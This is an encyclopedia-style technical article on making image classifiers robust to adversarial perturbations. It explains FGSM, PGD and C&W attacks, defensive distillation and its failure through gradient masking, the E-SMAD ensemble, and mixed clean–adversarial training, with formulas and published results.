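# Mixed adversarial training combined with defensive distillation

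## Attacks, soft labels and temperature

Mixed adversarial training combined with defensive distillation is a way of training neural networks, nearly always image classifiers, to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters the input to fool them. In mixed adversarial training, a network trains on both ordinary images and images altered by an attack algorithm. In distillation, a second network (the student) trains to reproduce the outputs of a first network (the teacher). *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed defensive distillation, a version of this technique meant to protect against attack. The combination first makes the teacher robust and then distils it, in the hope that the student, often a much smaller network, will be robust too. The "distillation attacks" in the news in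 2026 are something else. They are covert campaigns to copy the capabilities of commercial models, as Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) explains.

### How an attack works

An image classifier takes in pixel values and produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. During training, an algorithm measures the error on each image with a loss function, computes the gradient of the loss (how fast it changes as each parameter changes) and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjust the pixels to increase the loss.

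*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. If a classifier correctly assigns an image x to class c, an adversarial example is any valid image within distance ε of x for which the highest-scoring class is not c. The attacker's perturbation budget is ε, measured with a chosen distance metric.

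Most of the work on robust distillation measures distance by the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. The attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than ε. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets each colour value of each pixel move up or down by at most 8. (Other norms exist: ℓ0 counts the altered pixels, and ℓ2 is ordinary Euclidean distance.)

It may seem odd that changes this small do any harm. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained it with a linear unit, which multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The sum then shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The budget ε does not grow with the image, but the shift does, and even a tiny 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072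 input values. Neural networks, they argued, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work on them. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), is one line:

```
x_adv = x + ε · sign( ∇x L(θ, x, y) )
```

Here L is the loss, θ the parameters, y the correct label and ∇x the gradient with respect to the pixels. The attack moves every pixel value up or down by the full ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. The attacker then clips any value outside the valid range, a step *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes for pixel intensities between 0 and 255. With ε = 0.1, Goodfellow and colleagues made one network misclassify 87.15% of a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%.

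FGSM is exact only where the loss behaves linearly. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so a stronger attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. This is projected gradient descent (PGD):

```
x(k+1) = Π( x(k) + η · sign( ∇x L(θ, x(k), y) ) )
```

The step size is η, and the projection Π moves any pixel value that is more than ε from the original back to the nearest allowed value. PGD-20 is PGD with 20 steps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

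Two further attacks matter for testing. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presents the C&W attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class. It works on the logits rather than the probabilities that a network computes from them. Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning: two versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

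All but the last of these are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the network's architecture and parameters and can therefore compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, or perhaps knows roughly how the network was built. The attacker can still train a substitute network and attack that, and the resulting images often fool the target too. White-box attacks are nevertheless the harder test of a defense. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% against black-box ones.

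### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a specified attack and perturbation budget. The two can differ greatly. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet18 (a common 18-layer image network) on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and got 94.75% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy under PGD-20. With adversarial training, the same architecture reached 44.46% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was about 18 points lower, at 76.54%.

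Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true value, because the attack may miss adversarial examples that exist within the budget. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases. For 13 of the models, the drop was more than 10%. Older results based on FGSM or a short PGD run are therefore less reliable than results under AutoAttack.

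### What a soft label contains

The labels in a dataset are hard: for each image they name one class and nothing else. A trained network's output is richer. To turn logits into probabilities, the network applies the softmax function, which in distillation has an extra parameter T, the temperature:

```
p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)
```

Each z_i is a logit, and T is normally 1. Raising T flattens the probabilities, and as T goes to infinity they all approach 1/N, where N is the number of classes. A soft label is a teacher's full probability vector used as a training target.

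Suppose a teacher looks at a photograph of a cat and produces logits of 8 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for truck.

| Class | Logit | Hard label | Soft label, T = 1 | Soft label, T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 8 | 1 | 0.981 | 0.65 |
| Dog | 4 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.24 |
| Truck | 1 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.11 |

At T = 1 the soft label is barely distinguishable from the hard one. At T = 4 it clearly shows that this cat is much more like a dog than a truck, which the hard label leaves out. The ranking is the same at both temperatures, since dividing every logit by the same number cannot change their order. The temperature changes how much the lower ranks count in training.

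*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) illustrates this with handwritten digits. A good network might give one 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and reverse those probabilities for another 2. The ratios show which 2s look like 3s, but at T = 1 the probabilities are so close to zero that they hardly affect training.

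This information may also bear on robustness in particular. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) points out that when a network gives several classes a high probability, the image probably lies near a decision boundary, where the network's answer switches from one class to another. Adversarial examples lie just across such boundaries, so a soft label from a robust teacher roughly indicates which boundary is near and how near it is.

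Two results from Hinton and colleagues show how much a small "student" network can learn from a larger network's soft labels. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's soft labels at T = 20, it made 74. The large network had trained on digits shifted by up to two pixels in any direction, and the student gained some of the benefit although its own training images contained no shifts. Distilling a robust teacher on clean images rests on the hope that resistance to attacks will transfer in the same way. In another test, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's bias against that class, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, although it had learned about 3s only from the small probabilities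 of "3" in the soft labels of other digits.

### The distillation loss

To train a student on soft labels one needs a measure of how far its probabilities q are from the teacher's probabilities p. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

```
KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i · log(p_i / q_i)
```

The KL divergence between the teacher's and student's output vectors is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Some papers use the cross-entropy instead. Training is the same either way because, as Papernot and colleagues note, the cross-entropy is the KL divergence plus the entropy of the teacher's output, which the student cannot affect.

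Suppose one student produces the teacher's logits for the cat photograph exactly, (8, 4, 1), and another swaps the logits for dog and truck, giving (8, 1, 4). Both have a loss of 0.019 against the hard label, so training on hard labels would never distinguish them. The KL divergence from the teacher's output is zero for the first student, but for the second it is 0.05 at T = 1 and 0.09 at T = 4.

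The standard distillation loss combines the two kinds of label:

```
Loss = α · T² · KL(p_T ‖ q_T) + (1 − α) · CE(y, q)
```

The subscript T marks teacher and student probabilities computed at temperature T. CE is the cross-entropy between the correct hard label y and the student's output, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the soft-label and hard-label terms. Hinton and colleagues computed the hard-label term at temperature 1 and got their best results by weighting it considerably lower than the soft-label term. Goldblum and colleagues dropped the hard-label term in most of their experiments (α = 1). Current work on robustness, such as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), still uses a KL term, a temperature and a balancing factor.

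The factor T² looks arbitrary but has a simple origin. The gradient of the soft-label term with respect to a student logit z_i is (q_i − p_i)/T, and this shrinks twice over as T rises. The division by T shrinks it once. The flattening of both probability vectors, which brings q_i and p_i closer together, shrinks it again. When T is large compared with the logits, exp(z/T) is roughly 1 + z/T, and if the logits of each network average zero, the gradient comes to about

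```
(z_i − v_i) / (N · T²)
```

where v_i is the teacher's logit. In the cat example, for the student with dog and truck reversed, the gradient on the dog logit falls from about 0.0023 at T = 20 to 0.0006 at T = 40, close to the predicted factor of four. Without a correction, anyone who raised the temperature would also be turning down the teacher's influence relative to the hard labels, without meaning to. Multiplying by T² keeps the balance roughly constant. Since the 1/T² rule is a high-temperature approximation, the correction is only rough at low T.

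The formula also shows that at a very high temperature, the student learns to match each of the teacher's logits, including very low ones, which may be mostly noise. At lower temperatures, the very low logits have little effect on training.

### Why the scale of the logits matters to an attacker

Temperature divides the logits, and the size of the logits affects how well an attack works. FGSM and PGD follow a gradient that depends on how far the probability of the correct class is from 1. If the logits are large enough, the computer rounds that probability to 1 and the gradient to zero, so the attack does not change the input even though adversarial examples still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

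Croce and Hein showed on a published CIFAR-10 model that the scale of the logits can make PGD fail. With the original logits, the gradient vanished for almost every pixel value, and PGD was useless. Dividing the logits by a constant left the model's answers unchanged, but it made PGD work and gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness. Defensive distillation, which changes the temperature between training and use, also owed its apparent success to gradient masking, and Carlini and Wagner broke it in 2016. Anyone claiming that a distilled network is robust therefore has to rule out gradient masking, and the natural way is to test the network with attacks that work on logits or ignore gradients.

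### The combined procedure

Put together, the training runs as follows.

1. Train the teacher on a weighted mixture of clean images and adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the two equally, and most later work makes the examples with PGD.
2. Run the finished teacher on the training images at temperature T and keep its probability vectors as soft labels.
3. Train the student at the same temperature to match them. The student's inputs can be the clean images alone, which is cheap, or adversarial examples computed afresh against the student as it learns, which is slow but forces it to give the teacher's answer under attack.
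4. Set the temperature back to 1 and deploy the student.

Researchers have mostly studied one or two of these steps at a time, and the steps are still being revised. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) proposed altering each training image in two ways, once to make the student misclassify it and once to keep it no harder for the teacher to classify than the original.

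Whether the combination is worthwhile depends on how much of the teacher's robustness reaches the student, at which perturbation budgets the gain appears, and how much clean accuracy the student loses. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) reports that a more robust teacher often fails to help the student and sometimes does harm. Robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, because every change an attacker may make at 2/255 is also available at 8/255, so a student that is robust at 2/255 may lose most of its accuracy at 8/255. Adversarial training alone lowered the ResNet18's clean accuracy by 18 points before any distillation began.

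## Defensive distillation on its own

Papernot and colleagues used distillation as a defense without training on adversarial examples. Their teacher trains on clean images and hard labels, with its softmax at a high temperature T. As in the combined procedure, the student learns the teacher's soft labels at the same T and then runs at temperature 1.

The teacher and student have the same architecture because the goal is to resist attacks, not to compress the model. The defense requires one extra training run, and the defender does not have to predict which attack to expect.

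They tested the defense with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). It ranks pixels by how strongly each one pushes the output towards a chosen wrong class, changes the highest-ranked pixels by a large amount, and stops if it hasn't succeeded after altering 112 input values. They took 100 test images from each dataset and aimed every image at all nine wrong classes. The table shows the share of these attempts that succeeded.

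| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 50 | 1.45% | 6.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 points at every temperature. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) then repeated the MNIST experiment in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, using FGSM at ε = 0.3 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. FGSM succeeded 88.03% of the time on the plain network and less than 1.5% on a student trained at T = 100.

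These gains are large for so little work, and Papernot and colleagues wrote that the defense "does not start an arms race". They argued that existing attacks were already close to optimal against any model, so it was unclear how an attacker could benefit from knowing about the distillation.

### The argument from sensitivity

Their theoretical case rests on the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that records how much each output probability changes when each input value changes. For a softmax at temperature T, the entry for class i and input value x_j works out as

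```
∂p_i/∂x_j = (p_i / T) · ( ∂z_i/∂x_j − Σ_l p_l · ∂z_l/∂x_j )
```

The derivative of the network's output with respect to its input has the temperature, T, in its denominator. Papernot et al. therefore argued that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the network less sensitive to its input. Returning T to 1 does not change the weights, so they expected the lower sensitivity to persist at test time, though they said this step needed more formal analysis.

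The argument is weak even for fixed logits, because a higher temperature also flattens the probabilities, which increases sensitivity in a confident network. For two classes whose logits differ by 5, the leading probability p changes with the gap at a rate of p(1 − p)/T, which is 0.007 at T = 1, 0.039 at T = 5 and 0.012 at T = 20. The rate does not fall below its value at T = 1 until T is close to 40.

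The bigger problem is that the logits grow with the temperature. Training pushes the softmax output towards its target at any temperature, and since the softmax divides the logits by T, the network learns logits about T times larger. If z = T·u, the T in the formula cancels, and the network is exactly as sensitive during training as an ordinary one. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of a network's logits added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 after distillation at T = 100.

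When the defender sets T back to 1, those inflated logits go into the softmax undivided, and the student becomes extremely confident. In the original paper, Papernot and colleagues averaged the probability that a CIFAR-10 student trained at T = 20 gave its answers, counting wrong answers as zero, and got 81.06%. The student's accuracy was 81.39%, so its correct answers had an average probability above 99%.

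### How the gradient disappears

Suppose an ordinary network puts the correct class 5 logits ahead of its nearest rival. A student trained at T = 100 produces the same probabilities in training with a gap of 500. At T = 1, the rival's probability is then e^−500, or about 10^−217. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10^−45, so the computer stores a zero. (A gap of 104 would already be enough.)

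Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022) analyse this defense in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* using the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit, which equals the predicted probability minus the label. Here the gradient is 1 − 1 for the correct class and 0 − 0 for every other class. The gradient with respect to the pixels is therefore also zero, and FGSM leaves the image unchanged.

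FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a gradient of 10^−30 works as well as a gradient of 1, and small gradients alone would not have stopped the attack. Using 32-bit arithmetic, Papernot and colleagues found that the mean gradient was below 10^−40 for 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without distillation and for 7,908 at T = 100. They took this as evidence that the student was a smoother function. But 32-bit numbers lose precision at values that small, so for most images at T = 100, FGSM had almost no usable gradient.

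Inflating the logits does not move the decision boundary, because the boundary lies where two logits are equal, and equal logits stay equal when all of them are multiplied by 100. An image that was close to being misclassified is still close, so the student's apparent robustness is gradient masking.

An attacker can get the gradient back in two ways:

- **Divide the logits by 100 before the softmax.** The gap is 5 again, the rival's probability is 0.0067, and so is the gradient on its logit. Division changes no prediction, so any adversarial example found this way also fools the deployed student.
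- **Skip the softmax.** The attacker follows the gradient of the gap itself, the rival's logit minus the correct one. No exponential is involved, so nothing underflows.

Masking could also explain the result of a control experiment in the original paper. Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST network on uniformly smoothed labels, with 0.9 for the correct class and the same small value for every other class, and JSMA still succeeded 86% of the time. They concluded that distillation worked because of the teacher's information about which classes resemble each other. But training on smoothed labels doesn't inflate the logits, so one would expect JSMA to work on that network anyway.

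Tuna and colleagues point out that, in exact arithmetic, a targeted attack should work on a distilled network. Such an attack tries to raise the probability of one chosen wrong class, and the gradient on that class's logit is its probability minus 1, or about −1. Yet Carlini and Wagner found that L-BFGS, an older targeted attack, also stalled on distilled networks. This probably happened because the software rounded the probability to zero before taking its logarithm.

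### Carlini and Wagner's attacks

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, first broke the defense by fixing a flaw in JSMA. The published attack already used logits, but it failed on distilled networks because it gave every logit equal weight. If a very unlikely class's logit rises from −100 to −90, its probability is still practically zero, but the attack counted this as heavily as a change of 10 in the leading logit. Distillation magnified these irrelevant changes along with the relevant ones. An attack that uses logits therefore also has to compare the ones that determine the predicted class.

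Their repaired attack divided the logits by T before computing the output probabilities, differentiated those probabilities, and scored pixels with a simpler formula. Against an MNIST student trained at T = 100, it produced the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.7% of the image. On a network without distillation, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They cautioned that this comparison is not entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation made the attack harder.

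Their second paper that year introduced the three attacks now known as C&W, one for each of the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances. Each searches for a change δ that minimises

```
‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ),   where   f(x') = max( max_{i≠t} z_i(x') − z_t(x'), −κ )
```

The target class is t. The function f is positive as long as some other logit exceeds the target's, and κ sets how far the target's logit must exceed the others before the attack stops widening the gap. The algorithm searches for the smallest constant c that works, so the scale of the logits has little effect on it. If the logits are 100 times larger, a c 100 times smaller gives the same optimization problem.

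All three attacks found the chosen class for every image, with or without distillation at T = 100. The useful comparison is therefore how large a change they needed. These are Carlini and Wagner's averages for randomly chosen target classes:

| Distance | MNIST, plain | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
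| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

They concluded that distillation "has added almost no value". That seems right for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances grew by about 80%, which is more than their summary suggests. Even so, the ℓ∞ distance of 0.023 is less than 6/255, and an attacker who accepts any wrong class would need even less.

They also varied the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST. With the old JSMA, attack success fell steeply as the temperature rose, as the defense's inventors had found. With their ℓ2 attack, temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Raising the temperature had weakened the old attack but left the network about as vulnerable as before.

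Adversarial examples can fool a distilled student even when they are made without its gradients. Carlini and Wagner built examples against an ordinary MNIST network, using κ to make it misclassify them with high confidence, and then tested them on a student distilled at T = 100. At κ = 40, nearly all of them fooled the student. κ = 20 was enough for similar success between two ordinary networks, so distillation did make transfer somewhat harder.

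When they divided the logits by T and ran FGSM again, it still failed, and they could not explain why. Underflow may therefore not account for the whole drop from 88.03% to 1.5%. Their ℓ∞ attack still broke the defense, however. On distilled MNIST networks, it needed an average change of 0.18 for a random target and 0.25 for the hardest one, both below the 0.3 allowed for FGSM. For a typical image, adversarial examples existed well within that budget, but FGSM's single step did not find them.

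### The revised defense of 2017

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted the criticisms that the original defense masked gradients and that adversarial examples transferred to it from undefended networks. Their revision kept both networks at temperature 1 throughout, which removes the source of the inflated logits.

It also changed what the teacher passes on. They ran each training image through the teacher about 20 times with dropout switched on. Dropout disables a random selection of neurons, so the logits vary from run to run, and the variance σ(x) measures how unsure the teacher is. The student has one extra output, an outlier class for suspicious inputs. Its training label for an image x is

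```
correct class:   1 − α · σ(x)/σ_max
outlier class:   α · σ(x)/σ_max
all others:      0
```

with α = 0.9. A further term in the loss, aimed at very small perturbations, depends on the gap between the correct class's logit and its closest rival. These labels no longer contain any information about which classes resemble each other, so the soft labels that had motivated the original defense are gone. What is left is a student that learns to be wary where its teacher was unsure.

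On MNIST, the revised student's clean accuracy was 97.28%, against 98.41% for the undefended network, and it sent fewer than 1% of clean images to the outlier class. The undefended network misclassified between 90.8% and 96.0% of adversarial examples, depending on the attack. The revised student correctly classified or flagged as outliers a large fraction of the FGSM-type and JSMA examples whose perturbations had an ℓ2 size below 4. A version of the C&W attack still succeeded at some settings. Attacks transferred from other networks were about as successful as direct attacks, which is some evidence against gradient masking.

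Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary, and it covers only handwritten digits. They also suggested combining distillation with adversarial training, which is effective against the larger perturbations that their student model handled worst. Later work that uses robust teachers follows a similar idea.

### Signs of gradient masking

Other defenses have failed for the same reason. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from one leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. The causes of masking they describe include numerical instability, as in defensive distillation, operations with no derivative, randomness at test time, and very deep computations in which gradients vanish or explode.

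They list five warning signs. A defense in *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) shows none of them, and its figures are a useful example of healthy results. The percentages in the right-hand column are accuracy under attack.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious | A defense without the sign |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | Many small steps should do at least as well as one large step | 76.81% after 1 step of PGD, 44.83% after 40 |
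| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | Knowing the gradients should never hurt the attacker | 70.13% black-box, 44.83% white-box |
| An unlimited budget does not give 100% success | The attacker could replace the whole image | 0% |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | Blind search should lose to a useful gradient | None found in 100,000 random points per image |
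| A larger budget does not raise success | Every smaller change remains available | 44.83%, 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12% at 8, 16, 32 and 64/255 |

Passing these tests does not prove robustness, and Athalye and colleagues note that the signs may not catch every case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds several more checks. If doubling the number of attack steps raises the success rate, the original attack had not finished. The evaluation should include an attack that uses no gradients and a transfer attack from a similar network. Researchers should also try attacks that broke similar defenses, which for a distilled network means an attack on rescaled logits. Running several near-identical attacks adds little. The guide's examples are PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which differ only in that PGD starts from a random point within the budget while BIM starts from the clean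 image.

Flaws in attack software can also make any defense look better than it is. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found that the PGD code in the four most-used Python libraries returned the last image the attack produced, even when that image did not fool the network and an earlier one had.

### E-SMAD

Researchers have continued to build on defensive distillation. Tuna and colleagues passed the logits through a sigmoid or tanh function, trained at high temperature and dropped the temperature afterwards. Their stated aim was to make the gradient zero for targeted attacks as well, which is deliberate gradient masking. Mandal and Guo (2023), in *Improving Defensive Distillation using Teacher Assistant*, placed an intermediate network between teacher and student. They measured the average change that the C&W attacks needed, which is a much better metric, and reported an improvement in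 most cases.

A recent example is *E-SMAD* (Naseem, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which trains a teacher on clean images at T = 20 and distils it into three students with the same architecture. At test time it averages the students' logits. Its new feature is a separate temperature for each class. With ten classes, the temperatures could be the whole numbers from 20 to 29. The correct class always gets the lowest, and the others get the rest in a random order that differs from student to student.

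The students are meant to learn different decision boundaries, so that an image that fools one does not fool the others. Take the cat photograph from earlier, with teacher logits of 8 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for truck. With temperatures of 2, 3 and 11 for those classes, the soft label gives dog 6% and truck 2%. With 2, 11 and 3, it gives each of them about 2%. But the training procedure divides the student's logits by the same temperatures as the teacher's, so a student that copied the teacher's logits would have zero distillation loss under any ordering. The different temperatures change which mistakes are penalized most during training, but they do not require the students to learn different logits.

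Naseem and colleagues tested three temperature ranges on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The table shows how often each attack changed a correct answer into a wrong one.

| Dataset and attack | Teacher | E-SMAD, T from 2 to 11 | E-SMAD, T from 10 to 19 | E-SMAD, T from 20 to 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 7.7% | 5.1% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| MNIST, BIM | 22.3% | 10.2% | 3.7% | 1.8% |
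| MNIST, PGD | 54.2% | 16.0% | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| MNIST, C&W | 30.5% | 34.2% | 32.8% | 30.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | 88.0% | 73.6% | 43.4% | 22.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, BIM | 100% | 97.5% | 67.0% | 32.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD | 100% | 99.7% | 93.9% | 78.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, C&W | 99.5% | 98.2% | 97.0% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 90.8% | 87.8% | 63.3% | 34.9% |
| CIFAR-10, BIM | 99.5% | 99.6% | 69.9% | 40.5% |
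| CIFAR-10, PGD | 99.5% | 99.9% | 94.9% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10, C&W | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Clean accuracy did not drop, and on CIFAR-10 it rose from the teacher's 90.29% to 91.83% in the highest range. Naseem and colleagues conclude that E-SMAD substantially improves robustness, but acknowledge that PGD and C&W attacks remain a challenge on the harder datasets.

The figures resemble those for the original defense. Attacks that follow the loss gradient fail more often as the temperature rises, while the C&W attack, which works on logits, is barely affected. BIM and PGD both ran for 10 steps with the same step size and the same budget of 0.1, so they differed only in the random start. They did equally well against the CIFAR-10 teacher, but against E-SMAD in the highest temperature range, BIM succeeded 40.5% of the time and PGD 88.7%.

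Masking would produce this gap. If the gradient is zero at the clean image, BIM cannot take its first step, whereas PGD starts from a different point, where the gradient may be nonzero. FGSM also starts from the clean image, and its 34.9% is close to BIM's figure. The effect of the temperature range is also consistent with masking. If the logits grow in proportion to the temperature, a gap of 5 between logits becomes 25 at T = 5, which leaves a usable gradient, but 125 at T = 25, where the gradient underflows to zero.

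The teacher's result fits this explanation less well, because the teacher also trained at a high temperature and BIM still succeeded against it on 99.5% of CIFAR-10 images. That would make sense if the attacks on the teacher ran at T = 20, but the paper does not give the temperature used for those attacks.

The 40.5% for BIM is also implausibly good. It means that E-SMAD still classified about 55% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly at a budget of 0.1, even though it never saw an adversarial example in training. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network at 0.031, less than a third of that budget. Under PGD, E-SMAD's accuracy falls to about 10%.

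The MNIST results look much better but are weak evidence that the defense works. At a budget of 0.1, few adversarial examples may exist even without a defense, since Carlini and Wagner had to change pixels by 0.13 on average to reach even the easiest wrong class on an ordinary MNIST network. The C&W attack has no fixed budget and should succeed on practically every image, as it did in the original paper. Here it ran for at most 100 iterations per round, where Carlini and Wagner used 10,000, and it failed on about 70% of images even against the undefended teacher, so its failures cannot show that a defense works.

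The experiments properly test only one of the five warning signs of masking, and E-SMAD passes that test because iterative attacks beat FGSM. They use only one attack budget, so they can't show whether success rises with the budget or reaches 100%. Naseem and colleagues report no black-box attack, transfer attack or random search. E-SMAD had the best result in eight of twelve tests against three other ensemble defenses, but that ranking depends on the same attacks. An easy test is also missing, which is to divide the averaged logits by 25 and rerun BIM. The division would not change any predictions, so if BIM then succeeded about as often as PGD, the apparent robustness to BIM was masking.

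## Training the teacher on mixed clean and adversarial examples

The teachers in defensive distillation and E-SMAD trained on clean images alone, so they had no robustness to pass on. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues gave the simplest recipe for a robust network, a weighted sum of two losses:

```
Loss = α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x + ε · sign( ∇x L(θ, x, y) ), y)
```

The first term is the ordinary loss on a clean image. The second is the loss on an FGSM copy of the same image, with the same correct label. The algorithm makes a new copy at every update because the gradient changes as the network learns. The weight α is the clean term's share of the total loss. Goodfellow and colleagues set it to 0.5 and did not explore other values because this first guess worked well enough.

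On MNIST, with ε = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, this training cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. A control network trained on images with every pixel randomly moved up or down by ε still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, so random noise of the same size barely helped. The error rate on clean images also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%. But the 17.9% was measured with the same one-step attack that supplied the training examples, and later experiments showed that a low error rate measured this way can be weak evidence of robustness.

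### The ImageNet experiment

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio applied the idea to an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. At each training step, they took a small group of 32 images (a minibatch), replaced 16 of them with adversarial versions made against the current network, and updated the parameters on all 32 together. They found that having both kinds of image in every minibatch was important when the network uses batch normalization, which rescales each layer's values by their average and spread within the minibatch.

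Their loss controls the number of adversarial examples and their weight separately:

```
Loss = [ Σ_clean L(x_i, y_i) + λ · Σ_adv L(x_i_adv, y_i) ] / [ (m − k) + λ·k ]
```

Here m is the size of the minibatch, k the number of adversarial examples in it and λ the weight of each one relative to a clean image. They used m = 32, k = 16 and λ = 0.3. The denominator is then 16 + 4.8 = 20.8, so the clean images have 16/20.8, or 77%, of the weight in the loss. This corresponds to an α of about 0.77 in Goodfellow and colleagues' notation, even though half the images were adversarial.

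For the adversarial half, they used a one-step attack that moves the image towards the class the network considers least likely. Networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that ε, so they drew a new ε for each image from the absolute value of a normal distribution with standard deviation 8, cut off at 16, on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. About half the images therefore got an ε of 5 or less.

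The table shows accuracy on clean images and at four budgets. The multi-step attack aims at the same least likely class.

| Attack | Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | Ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One-step | Mixed | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Multi-step | Ordinary | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
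| Multi-step | Mixed | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

Mixed training appears to defend almost completely against the one-step attack while lowering clean accuracy by less than one point, but it does almost nothing against the multi-step attack. The one-step results also suggest that the defense is weaker than it appears, because accuracy rises slightly between ε = 2 and ε = 8, and true robust accuracy cannot rise with the perturbation budget.

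Kurakin and colleagues reported this failure but noted that multi-step examples transfer poorly between networks. At ε = 16, only 13% of the multi-step examples that fooled one copy of Inception v3 also fooled another, compared with 56 to 58% of FGSM examples. An attacker without access to the network would therefore probably use one-step examples. They also tried training on multi-step examples, got no benefit, and suspected that they needed much larger networks.

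They tested the clean–adversarial ratio as well. The second column below assumes that λ stayed at 0.3.

| Adversarial images out of 32 | Their share of the loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 8, one-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 78.2% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 4% | 78.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 9% | 78.1% | 72.6% |
| 16 | 23% | 77.6% | 76.1% |
| 24 | 47% | 77.1% | 76.2% |
| 32 | 100% | 76.3% | 75.9% |

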